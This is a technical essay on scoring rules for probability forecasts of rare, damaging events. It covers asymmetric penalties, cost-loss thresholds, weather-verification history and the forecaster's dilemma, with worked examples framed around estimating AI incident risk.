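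Making the penalties clearly unequal for small errors makes them extremely unequal for large ones. For the rule to penalize an underestimate by a factor of 1.1 twice as much as an overestimate by the same factor, α must be about 7. It would then penalize a tenfold underestimate 4.4 million times as much as a tenfold overestimate, so the score of almost any forecaster who is unsure of their own estimate would depend only on a few underestimates.

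### The penalties after each outcome

So far we have compared regrets, which depend on p. A forecaster instead receives a penalty after the event occurs or fails to occur, and we must calculate this penalty from the integrals for S(r, 1) and S(r, 0).

With w = 1/c, the penalty is −ln r − 1 + r if the event occurs and r if it doesn't. Elliott and colleagues list the reward form of this rule as one that gives heavy weight to people who are extremely averse to missed events. The rule's regret is p ln(p/r) + r − p.

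With w = 1/c², the first integral gives 1/r + ln r, apart from a constant. The second becomes the integral of 1/c, which is infinite if it starts from zero, so it has to start somewhere else. Starting it from 1 gives ln r. The expected penalty is then p/r + ln r, whose derivative, −p/r² + 1/r, is zero at r = p. Subtracting the honest forecaster's expected penalty, 1 + ln p, leaves

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1,

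which is the Itakura–Saito loss.

The next table applies both rules to a forecaster who believes 1%.

| Weight | Report | Penalty if event | Penalty if none | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/c | 0.1% | 5.91 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 1/c | 1% | 3.62 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1/c | 10% | 1.40 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 1/c² | 0.1% | 993.1 | −6.9 | 6.70 |
| 1/c² | 1% | 95.4 | −4.6 | 0 |
| 1/c² | 10% | 7.7 | −2.3 | 1.40 |

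Honesty is the best policy under either rule, but tenfold overestimates cost more with 1/c and tenfold underestimates cost more with 1/c².

The negative numbers are rewards, and under 1/c² they have no limit. If nothing happens, a report of one in a million earns 13.8 points and a report of one in a billion earns 20.7. The penalty after an event grows much faster, as 1/r, so honesty still has the best expected score. But with few forecasts and rare events, a forecaster may never incur the penalty. Suppose a forecaster who believes 0.1% makes 100 independent forecasts and reports one in a million each time. There is a 90% chance that no event occurs and the forecaster finishes 691 points ahead of someone honest. If a single event occurs, the forecaster loses about a million points.

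Under the condition Buja and colleagues give for avoiding unlimited rewards, a rule with weight c^(−α) must have α below 2. Itakura–Saito, where α = 2, just fails this condition. In 2005 they knew of no proposed scoring rule that gave unlimited rewards. With α between 3/2 and 2, rewards remain limited and an underestimate receives a larger penalty than an overestimate off by the same factor, but the asymmetry is modest. At α = 1.75, a tenfold underestimate receives about 2.2 times the penalty of a tenfold overestimate, and this ratio stays below 4.8 for any α below 2.

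Even with limited rewards, a report of r = 0 has infinite regret for any α of 1 or more, unless p is also zero. The log score has the same property, which some people regard as a virtue because calling a possible event impossible is a very serious mistake. But it is inconvenient for comparing algorithms, because one that searches for harmful outputs and finds none may return an estimate of zero, and a single infinite loss makes its average loss infinite regardless of its other estimates.

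### Putting a floor under the probabilities

Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss solves both problems by moving the weight slightly to the left:

w(c) = (c + ε)^(−α),

where ε is a small positive number. The weight now has a maximum of ε^(−α) at zero instead of rising without limit, so both integrals are finite for every report. The rule remains strictly proper, because the new weight is still positive everywhere.

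With α = 2, the penalties become

For a reported probability r and a constant ε > 0, the penalty is (1 − r)/(r + ε) − ln((1 + ε)/(r + ε)) if the event occurs and ln(1 + r/ε) − r/(r + ε) if it doesn't.

A forecaster who reports zero and sees no event now receives a penalty of exactly zero, the best possible score, and no report earns an unlimited reward. If the event does occur after a report of zero, the penalty is about 1/ε, which is very large but finite. The regret is the old Itakura–Saito formula with ε added to both the belief and the report:

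(p + ε)/(r + ε) − ln((p + ε)/(r + ε)) − 1.

When an algorithm estimates a known frequency, q takes the place of p.

If ε is much larger than the frequencies in question, the weight is nearly constant across them and the loss behaves like squared error. With ε at one in a million and q at one in a billion, a tenfold overestimate produces nearly 100 times the loss of a tenfold underestimate, even though α is 2 and the evaluator wanted to penalize underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu prove how small ε must be to prevent this. Their default is one hundredth of the smallest true frequency divided by the largest error factor of interest. With α = 2, this default lowers the loss by at most about 2% for any error within that range.

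The drawback of a very small ε is that it makes the loss for a zero estimate very large. In tests with α = 2, Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. A zero estimate then has a loss of about 3,000 if the true frequency is one in a billion and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000, whereas a tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7 in both cases. Halving ε would roughly double the loss for every zero estimate. An average loss that includes even a few zero estimates therefore depends heavily on the ε that the evaluator chose for convenience.

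Another problem with averaging over events of very different rarity is that the same relative error can count far more for some events than for others. For a fixed error factor, the regret is proportional to p^(2−α), apart from the effect of ε. When α is 2, a tenfold error counts equally however rare the event is. When α is 3/2, a tenfold error on a one-in-100,000 event counts 100 times as much as one on a one-in-a-billion event, and under the Brier score it counts 100 million times as much. When α is 3, the error on the rarer event counts 10,000 times as much as the error on the more common one.

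Parulekar and Liu correct for this by multiplying each event's loss by q^(α−2) before averaging. They can also multiply by q^(−γ), with a positive γ, to give the rarest events more influence. Neither factor creates a reason to misreport, because both depend on the true frequency q and not on the estimate. The correction requires knowing q, so an evaluator who has only a record of which events occurred can't use it.

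The recommended α is 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing ordinary products, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. Ignoring ε, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is between 1.9 and 8.9 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate in the middle range, and between 100 and about 350,000 times in the range for catastrophic risks. An auditor who only follows the recommendation for catastrophic risks has therefore settled little about how much more heavily to penalize underestimates.

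### Other meanings of asymmetry

Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) also introduced a family of "asymmetric" proper rules, but it uses the word in a different sense. Under the usual rules, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is one half. This makes it hard to compare forecasters in different conditions, since a forecaster in a desert can score well on rain forecasts without much skill. Winkler's rules move the probability with the worst expected score away from one half, and he applied one of them to rain and snow forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

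A rule can be asymmetric in Winkler's sense and still penalize underestimates and overestimates equally. For example, an evaluator could use the Brier score but subtract 0.9 from the penalty whenever the event occurs. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p then expects a penalty of p(1 − p) − 0.9p, which is highest at p = 5% instead of at 50%, as under the ordinary Brier score. But the subtraction doesn't depend on the report, so the regret from reporting r instead of p is still (r − p)², and an underestimate raises the expected penalty as much as an overestimate of the same size.

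When forecasting a quantity, a forecaster reports a whole distribution and can get its width wrong as well as its centre. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that common proper rules favour one kind of mistake over the other. If the outcome follows a normal distribution and the forecaster gets the mean right, halving the standard deviation gives a regret of 0.81 under the log score, while doubling it gives 0.32, so the overconfident forecast does worse. Under the continuous ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities and is popular in weather forecasting, doubling gives exactly twice the regret of halving. Under both rules, a normal forecast centred too high has the same regret as one centred too low by the same amount.

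Which error a proper rule punishes more can depend on the shape of the distribution. In forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, which have a long tail of high values, Buchweitz and colleagues found that forecasts shifted down got better log scores than those shifted up by the same amount.

One of their results applies directly to forecasts of how many AI incidents will occur in a year. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events, the log score penalizes overestimating the rate by a given factor more than underestimating it by the same factor. For a true rate λ and a forecast rate μ, the regret is λ ln(λ/μ) + μ − λ, the same formula as for a yes-or-no event with the weight 1/c. A tenfold overestimate therefore produces 4.8 times as much regret as a tenfold underestimate. An evaluator who switches from probabilities to counts and keeps the log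 score will still penalize low estimates less when errors are measured by ratio.

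## Which decisions justify giving low probabilities more weight?

Any non-negative weight function produces a proper rule, so an evaluator cannot use the mathematics alone to decide how much weight to give low probabilities. Meteorologists choose weights for their own forecasts based on what people do with a forecast and how much they lose when it misleads them.

### Paying for protection or risking the loss

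Their usual tool is the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922, though later writers often cite a 1952 paper by Thompson. The model has one user, one harmful event and one precaution, which costs C and prevents the harm completely. Without the precaution, the user loses L if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

A user who takes the precaution pays C in either case. A user who does nothing expects to lose pL. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or

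p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio, and it is the user's threshold for acting.

Suppose a developer can fix a flaw by delaying a release, which would cost $10 million, and an incident caused by the flaw would do $10 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of an incident is above 0.1%. The expected damage is $5 million if a forecaster reports 0.05% and $10,000 if the forecaster reports 0.0001%, so the developer should release on schedule in both cases, even though one report is 500 times the other. Reports of 0.2% and 20% would both lead to a delay.

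If the probability is really 0.2%, releasing the system has an expected loss of $20 million, while delaying it costs $10 million. A developer who releases it because of a report of 0.05% is therefore $10 million worse off on average, and would lose the same amount with a report of 0.0001%. In general, a report on the wrong side of a threshold c costs the user L × |p − c|.

### One user's regret as a score

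An evaluator could penalize the forecaster by the amount the user's mistakes cost. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) measures each mistake against what the user would have spent with perfect foresight. A false alarm wastes C. A missed event costs the user L, but perfect foresight would still have cost C, so the mistake costs L − C. In the example, a false alarm costs $10 million and a miss costs $9.99 billion.

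Dividing by L gives penalties of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Scores with these penalties are the components of every proper rule in Schervish's representation, and meteorologists call them elementary scores.

A miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm here, yet the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is 0.05% expects a penalty of about $5 million for a report below the threshold and about $10 million for one above it. Multiplying the Brier penalty for disasters by 999 would raise this forecaster's best report to about 33%. The elementary score avoids that because it depends only on which side of the threshold the report falls, and the threshold already reflects the cost of a miss.

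The score is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 0.05% gets the same penalty for reporting 0.05%, 0.0001% or zero, so they have no incentive to report the honest number.

### Adding up the users

Most estimates inform more than one decision. If an evaluator adds up the regrets of several users, the forecaster has a reason to be on the right side of every user's threshold. Every proper rule is a weighted sum of elementary scores, so it measures the total regret of some imaginary population of users. If the rule is strictly proper, those users' thresholds are spread throughout the range from 0 to 1. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, therefore recommend choosing the population first and using whatever rule follows from it.

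The population can also be a single organisation with many options. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, treat the choice of how much protection to buy as a series of yes-or-no choices about the next unit. A developer deciding how many safeguards to install faces similar choices. A cheap filter may be worthwhile once the probability of catastrophe reaches 0.01%, and a six-month delay only once it reaches 5%, so one developer can have many thresholds.

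Whether an underestimate or an overestimate misleads a user depends on the probability at which that user would act. Suppose the true probability of an incident is 0.3%, and one user would act at 0.1% or above, while another would act only at 1% or above. An estimate of 0.03%, ten times too low, would mislead only the first user, and an estimate of 3%, ten times too high, would mislead only the second.

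If both users stand to lose $1 billion, the low report costs 0.2% of that, or $2 million, and the high report costs 0.7%, or $7 million, so the overestimate is worse. Suppose instead that protection would cost each user $1 million. The user with the 0.1% threshold still has $1 billion at stake, but the user with the 1% threshold has only $100 million. The low report still costs $2 million, but the high report now costs $0.7 million, so the underestimate is worse. The thresholds and errors are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in the sums at stake.

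The general formula follows directly. Let n(c) be the density of users at threshold c, so that n(c)dc of them have thresholds in a narrow band around c, and let L(c) be the loss that each of them faces. Each user on the wrong side of the report has a regret of L(c) × |c − p|, so the total is

∫ |c − p| n(c) L(c) dc, for c between p and r.

This is the regret formula for a proper rule with the weight

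w(c) = n(c) L(c).

The weight at any probability is the density of decisions that turn on it, multiplied by the size of the loss in each.

### Evenly spread thresholds

In 1966, the American meteorologist Allan Murphy found that the Brier score represents users who all face the same loss and whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. His result concerns the Brier skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on always stating the event's long-run frequency. A perfect forecast scores 1. Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* that this score equals the forecast's average economic value to these users. For them, n and L in the formula above are both constant, so w is constant too.

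This population is a poor model of people facing a catastrophe. Half of its users have thresholds above 50%, so their precautions cost more than half of what they could lose. If they could lose $10 billion, their precautions would cost more than $5 billion, and they would take them only if the disaster were more likely than not. Only one user in a thousand has a threshold below 0.1%. The Brier score therefore gives almost no weight to the decisions where a rare, enormous loss matters most.

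Even ordinary weather decisions have low thresholds. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for raisin growers, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In one of Richardson's examples, forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06. But the users who benefited most, who had low thresholds, saved about 60% of what perfect forecasts would have saved them. The Brier score averaged their savings with those of many users who gained almost nothing from the forecasts.

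### Thresholds on a logarithmic scale

An evaluator who doesn't know the users' thresholds might reasonably assume that they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%. Their density n(c) is then proportional to 1/c. With this density, the weight depends on how the stakes vary with the threshold.

If every user faces the same loss, L is constant and

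w(c) = 1/c.

This scoring rule is nearly the log score when probabilities are small, and it penalizes a tenfold overestimate more than a tenfold underestimate. Users with low thresholds differ from other users only in that their precautions are cheaper.

If every user pays the same cost C for protection, the loss must be L(c) = C/c, because c is C/L. The weight is then

w(c) = (1/c) × (C/c) = C/c².

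Apart from the constant C, this is the Itakura–Saito weight, which penalizes underestimation more than overestimation. Users with low thresholds now have more to lose than other users.

Other weights correspond to other patterns of stakes. The table assumes throughout that thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and it compares one user with another whose threshold is ten times lower.

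| Weight | Loss at the lower threshold | Cost of protection at the lower threshold | Error by a given factor that costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant (Brier) | 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller | overestimate |
| 1/c | the same | 10 times smaller | overestimate |
| c^(−3/2) | 3.2 times larger | 3.2 times smaller | neither |
| 1/c² (Itakura–Saito) | 10 times larger | the same | underestimate |
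| 1/c³ | 100 times larger | 10 times larger | underestimate |

Whether underestimates deserve the heavier penalty depends on why precautions are worth taking at low probabilities. If thresholds are low mostly because safeguards against ordinary losses are cheap, the evaluator should use a weight like 1/c. If they are low mostly because the losses would be enormous, the evaluator has a case for 1/c² or steeper. People can investigate and argue about these reasons in a way they can't about a bare preference for caution.

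The table also helps in judging the exponents of 3 to 6 that Parulekar and Liu recommend for catastrophic risks. An exponent of 3 is defensible if the worst disasters also call for more expensive precautions. With an exponent of 6, a user whose threshold is ten times lower would have to face a loss 100,000 times larger and pay 10,000 times as much for protection. If all precautions cost the same, each factor-of-ten range of thresholds would instead have to contain 10,000 times as many decisions as the range above it. Neither seems likely over more than a very narrow range of probabilities.

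These patterns also cannot extend to arbitrarily low thresholds. If a precaution costs $10 million, a threshold of one in ten million implies a loss of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. An evaluator who thinks no relevant decision has a lower threshold can set the weight to zero below that point. With the weight 1/c², this cut-off prevents infinite penalties and unlimited rewards, as Parulekar and Liu's ε does, but it is based on the users' stakes rather than numerical convenience. However, the rule no longer distinguishes between reports below the cut-off.

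Some people object to giving tiny probabilities this much weight. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who complained that the log score treats calling a very improbable event impossible as "an unforgivable sin". He considered this value judgement unacceptable. The cost-loss model suggests that whether he is right depends on the precautions available. Against a $10 billion loss, a precaution that costs $10,000 is worthwhile at any probability above one in a million, so a false report of zero could do real harm. If no such precaution is available, Selten is right and the extra weight serves no purpose.

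Flores and colleagues raise a related objection in medicine. The log score spreads thresholds evenly in log odds, over a range that critics consider too broad to be clinically useful. Flores and colleagues therefore ask experts for lower and upper bounds on how common a disease is, which moves the threshold much as costs do, and average only between those bounds. They also warn that "uniform" uncertainty about costs means different things depending on how the costs are described. For example, an evaluator who says only that thresholds are uniform on a log scale has not said whether the losses or the costs of protection are equal, which leaves the choice between 1/c and 1/c² open.

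### Comparing forecasts at each threshold

An evaluator who can't settle on a weight can show the results for every threshold instead. A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold c, and lower curves are better. With the customary doubling of each elementary score, the area under the curve is the average Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, the first forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which proper rule the evaluator uses.

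Dimitriadis and colleagues compared two forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017, a Korean one called ASSA and one from Trinity College Dublin called MCSTAT. ASSA had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite, while MCSTAT's was 0.587. The Murphy diagram shows that MCSTAT was better for users with thresholds up to about 30% and ASSA for those above 50%. An evaluator who chose by Brier score would therefore have given users with low thresholds the worse forecast. The American NOAA forecast was better than ASSA at every threshold, so the choice between those two did not depend on the user's threshold.

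Relative economic value presents the same information as a share of the possible savings. Its formula is

V = (E₀ − E)/(E₀ − E₁),

where E is the user's expense when following the forecast, E₀ the expense of the cheaper fixed policy, either always or never taking the precaution, and E₁ the expense with perfect foresight. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means that the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

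Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI systems would cause an incident, and a precaution that prevents it costs $1 million per system. An auditor flags 100 systems, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, and the users take the precaution for each flagged system.

| Loss per incident | Threshold | Best fixed policy | Following the auditor | Perfect foresight | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2% | $500 million | $200 million | $10 million | 0.61 |
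| $100 million | 1% | $1 billion | $300 million | $10 million | 0.71 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $2.1 billion | $10 million | −1.11 |

The audit is most valuable to users whose threshold equals the long-run frequency of the event, here 1%. Richardson shows that this holds in general. For users who could lose $1 billion, relying on the audit is worse than having no audit, because the two incidents it misses cost more than taking the precaution every time. These users need the auditor's probabilities so that they can act on suspicions too weak to justify a flag.

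Palmer and Richardson found this pattern in European rain forecasts. A single best-guess forecast had no value for users with very high or very low thresholds. An ensemble, which runs a weather model many times and uses the share of runs with rain as the probability, had value for a much wider range of users.

The difference in value between two good forecasts can also depend on the decision they inform. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model of the same name with the leading European ensemble. For users who prepare for a tropical cyclone once its probability reaches 1%, the model's relative value was 11% higher than the ensemble's one day ahead, 38% higher three days ahead and 106% higher five days ahead.

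### Scoring tiered warnings

Many warnings use labels instead of probabilities. Taggart and colleagues designed the Fixed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) score for such warnings. It adds up elementary scores at the boundaries between the labels. Its users have to specify where the boundaries are, how much each one matters, and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

The method would suit developers who describe risks as "very low" or "low". Suppose a company calls a risk "very low" below 0.1%, "low" from there to 1% and "elevated" above 1%. Crossing the lower boundary triggers a $10 million precaution against a $10 billion loss, and crossing the upper one triggers another $10 million precaution against a separate $1 billion loss. Adding the regrets gives these penalties:

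| Label | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 | $10.98 billion |
| Low | $10 million | $0.99 billion |
| Elevated | $20 million | 0 |

An assessor who believes the probability is 0.5% expects a penalty of $54.9 million for choosing "very low", $14.9 million for "low" and $19.9 million for "elevated". The assessor therefore does best by choosing "low", the label that matches that belief.

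The choice of boundaries can change which forecaster scores better. Loveday and colleagues compared automated thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia with official ones, which meteorologists produced by editing the automated forecasts. In the summer of 2022–23, the official next-day forecasts had the better Brier score. But the automated ones did slightly better, by about 0.003, on a FIRM score with equal weights at 9.5% and 29.5%, the boundaries of the Australian weather bureau's warning categories.

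Loveday and colleagues found that the official forecasts did worse at thresholds of roughly 22% to 29%. They attribute this to meteorologists capping probabilities just below 30% to match a separate outlook that listed thunderstorms as "possible". The capping helped users with thresholds of 30% or more but hurt those with thresholds just below that. The reversal is weak evidence about which forecast was better, because the official forecasts were clearly better at 9.5% and the difference at 29.5% was not statistically significant.

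A FIRM score can also weight outcomes by severity. In a test on rainfall at 110 places in New South Wales, Taggart and colleagues penalized a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm, so forecasters should warn when the probability exceeds 25%. They gave the boundary for very heavy rain, 100 mm in a day, four times the weight of the 50 mm boundary. The automated and official forecasts received almost equal total penalties, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official forecasts' penalty. Anyone who considered misses more than three times as bad as false alarms would have had good reason to prefer the official forecasts.

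### Objections to using thresholds

The most obvious difficulty is that people disagree about the thresholds. Taggart and colleagues report that weather agencies seldom choose them explicitly, and that a range of values may suit a public warning service, which must weigh missed events against false alarms that lead people to stop responding. Ben Bouallègue (2023), in *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events*, uses a score that assumes lower cost-loss ratios for rarer events, but describes this relationship as purely theoretical. Estimates for AI are likely to be at least as uncertain, because a global catastrophe has no market price.

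Even people who agree about the damage may disagree about whose losses count. If the developer in the first example would have to pay only $100 million of the $10 billion in damage, its own threshold is 10%, while society's is 0.1%. An evaluator who based the threshold on developers' own costs and losses would, from the public's point of view, give low probabilities far too little weight. A regulator's limit would supply a threshold, but someone would still have to decide whose losses it should reflect.

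The model also assumes that users care only about their average expense. A company that would go bankrupt from a $10 billion loss might pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, which lowers its threshold. Richardson deals with this by measuring outcomes in utility (how good or bad they are for the user) instead of money. That keeps the mathematics the same but makes the threshold harder for anyone else to check.

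Protection may also work only partly. If a precaution prevents a fraction e of the loss, taking it costs C + (1 − e)pL on average, and doing nothing costs pL. The user should act when

p > C/(eL).

If the $10 million delay prevents only a tenth of the expected damage, perhaps because a competitor releases a similar system anyway, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%. A reported probability of 0.5% would then favour release over delay. Flores and colleagues give a more general formula for any set of four payoffs. The threshold is the net cost of acting when nothing happens, divided by the sum of that cost and the net benefit of acting when the event occurs.

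To account for partial protection in the weight, the evaluator only has to replace the whole loss with the part that the precaution could prevent. The argument for 1/c² still holds, because equal protection costs imply that the preventable loss is C/c. But people who disagree about whether a safeguard works will now disagree about where its threshold lies, and there is little evidence about how well many AI safeguards work.

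Being too confident about the threshold creates a different problem, because a scoring rule built for one decision gives forecasters no reason to be precise anywhere else. Loveday and colleagues simulated events whose true probabilities were all below 50%, and compared a forecaster who reported them correctly with one who reported half of each. A score based only on thresholds above 50% gives both forecasters the same result, because neither ever reports more than 50%. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.100 for the accurate forecaster, 0.106 for the one who halved every probability, and 0.125 for one who doubled every probability. Even the Brier score therefore penalized the underestimates only about a quarter as much as the overestimates.

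The missing precision matters when the threshold changes. Suppose a forecaster has spent a year estimating AI risks for the developer whose threshold is 0.1%, and has learned to report zero for anything clearly below it. If engineers find a fix that costs $10,000 instead of $10 million, the threshold falls to one in a million. The developer needs to know which of those risks are one in 10,000 and which are one in a billion, but the old reports are all zero. A scoring rule that put some weight on other thresholds that might become relevant would have given the forecaster a reason to distinguish these risks.

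## What has weather forecasting learned about scoring rare, damaging events?

Meteorologists were arguing about how to score forecasts of rare, damaging events long before they had the cost-loss model. The argument began in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May, Finley stated twice a day for each of 18 districts whether conditions favoured tornadoes, and then checked whether one had appeared. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the totals:

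| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his tornado forecasts by the share that were correct, which was 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have done better by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That forecast would have been correct 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

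Finley's forecasts look more useful on other measures. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, lists several that meteorologists still use. The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 out of 51, or 55%. The false alarm ratio is the share of his tornado forecasts that were wrong, 72 out of 100. The threat score, which Gilbert proposed, leaves out cases where no tornado was forecast and none occurred. It divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives 28/123, or 23%. Someone who never forecast a tornado would score zero on both the hit rate and the threat score.

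The share of correct forecasts gives a missed tornado the same weight as a false alarm, which suits only a user who would take shelter once the probability of a tornado reached 50%. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.85% of his forecasts of no tornado. Anyone whose threshold for taking shelter was between those two figures would have done better by following his forecasts than by always or never sheltering.

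### Measures that favour warning

Gilbert objected that Finley's measure favoured never forecasting a tornado. Many of its replacements have the opposite fault, because forecasters can improve their scores by forecasting an event they think probably won't happen.

A forecaster who always warns gets a perfect hit rate, and one who almost never warns gets the best false alarm ratio, so agencies often report the two together. Taggart and colleagues describe the Australian weather bureau's yearly targets for fire weather warnings, which are a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40%. Late in the year, a forecaster whose hit rate was well above target but who had too many false alarms would have the best chance of meeting both targets by warning only when dangerous fire weather was almost certain.

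The threat score combines hits, misses and false alarms in one number, but it too can be improved by extra warnings. Suppose a forecaster's threat score so far is T, and the next event has probability p. A warning always adds one case to the bottom of the fraction, and adds one to the top if the event occurs. Staying silent adds one to the bottom only if the event occurs. Comparing the two expected scores shows that a warning is better whenever

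p > T/(1 + T).

With Finley's score of 0.228, the threshold is 18.5%. If Finley had believed the chance of a tornado was 20% on 100 more occasions, forecasting "tornado" each time would have added about 20 hits and 80 false alarms, bringing the threat score to 48/223, or 0.215. Forecasting "no tornado" each time would have added about 20 misses, bringing the score to 28/143, or 0.196. Always forecasting "tornado" scores higher, even though each of those forecasts is four times as likely to be wrong as right.

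The threshold also depends on the forecaster's past success. It is 50% for a forecaster with a perfect record and 9% for one with a threat score of 10%, so less skilful forecasters have reason to warn at lower probabilities.

Some researchers apply the threat score to probabilities by trying every possible cut-off and keeping the highest score. This method doesn't detect exaggeration. In Loveday and colleagues' simulation, the best threat score was 0.214 whether a forecaster reported the true probabilities, halved them or doubled them.

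In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, the hit rate minus the share of occasions without an event that drew a false alarm. Finley's forecasts scored 0.523. One more hit would have added 1/51 to this score and one more false alarm would have subtracted 1/2,752, so a hit was worth 54 false alarms. A forecaster therefore does best by warning whenever the probability is above the event's long-run frequency, here 1.8%. Weather services still use measures derived from Peirce's to score warnings with several levels. If serious incidents followed one AI deployment in 1,000, an evaluator who used Peirce's measure would encourage auditors to flag every system with a risk above that rate.

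The Extremal Dependence Score, which the German Weather Service has used for short-range warnings, depends heavily on how many warnings a forecaster issues. A forecaster gets the best result by always forecasting the event, so the score's inventors recommend first adjusting the forecasts to give as many warnings as there are events.

A low threshold for warning may well be right for tornadoes, since a miss can kill people. But under these measures, the threshold depends on the forecaster's record or the event's frequency instead of the users' costs and losses. It also changes as the record grows, so nobody can tell users in advance how likely an event must be to trigger a warning. A score with fixed penalties for misses and false alarms, like the FIRM score, avoids this.

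### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

Gilbert and Peirce counted all of Finley's forecasts, but public discussion of a forecaster's record often starts after a disaster and considers only whether anyone predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter because they had not warned the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

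If people examine forecasts only when a catastrophe has occurred, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict one, and an honest forecaster looks worse than someone who exaggerates all the time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

They demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know beforehand, which accounted for a third of the variance, and a random part that nobody could know. The "perfect" forecaster reported the knowable part. The "extremist" reported the knowable part plus 2.5. A third forecaster always reported the long-run average.

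| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's error was ten times the perfect forecaster's. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist won.

This happens because very large outcomes are usually partly luck. The largest 5% average about 2.06 in this setting, and only a third of that, about 0.69, was predictable. The best possible forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low in these cases, although it has no bias overall. The extremist's forecasts average about 3.19, which is only 1.1 too high. Someone who wanted the best record on extreme outcomes would add 1.4 to every forecast, including those for ordinary days.

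Reporting a full probability distribution instead of a single number doesn't solve this problem. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had an average log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist again scored better, with 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because an honest forecaster then predicts most disasters. It is strongest when much of what happens is unpredictable, as seems true of severe AI failures. Reviews of forecasts held only after such failures are therefore likely to favour whoever gave the highest probabilities of disaster.

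In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. The paper's example is a supermarket that forecasts sales of thousands of items. Every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so all of those forecasts were too high, however good the method. But among items forecast to sell five, average sales should be five.

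The same check works for probabilities. Suppose a perfectly calibrated auditor gives 900 AI systems a 1% chance of an incident and 100 systems a 10% chance. About 9 systems in the first group and 10 in the second will have incidents, so checking each group separately will show rates that match the forecasts. Someone who looks only at the 19 systems that had incidents will find that the auditor gave them an average risk of 5.7%, and may wrongly conclude that the auditor badly underestimated the danger.

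### Giving severe outcomes more weight

An evaluator may still have good reason to care more about forecasts of severe events than of mild ones. The remedy that Lerch and colleagues describe is the threshold-weighted score. It applies when a forecaster gives a whole distribution for some quantity, such as the damage from AI incidents next year. Let F(z) be the reported probability that damage will be z or less. The score is

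∫ w(z) (F(z) − I(z))² dz,

where I(z) is 1 if actual damage was z or less and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for one yes-or-no question, whether damage will stay within z. The evaluator chooses w(z) to decide how much the question about each level of damage counts. If w is constant, the result is the ordinary continuous ranked probability score.

Suppose an evaluator gives weight only to damage levels above $1 billion. A forecaster who reports a 5% chance that damage will exceed one of those levels gets a penalty of 0.0025 at that level if damage stays below it and 0.9025 if damage exceeds it. A second forecaster, who reports 60%, gets penalties of 0.36 and 0.16. The second forecaster has a smaller penalty after a disaster but a much larger one in every quiet year.

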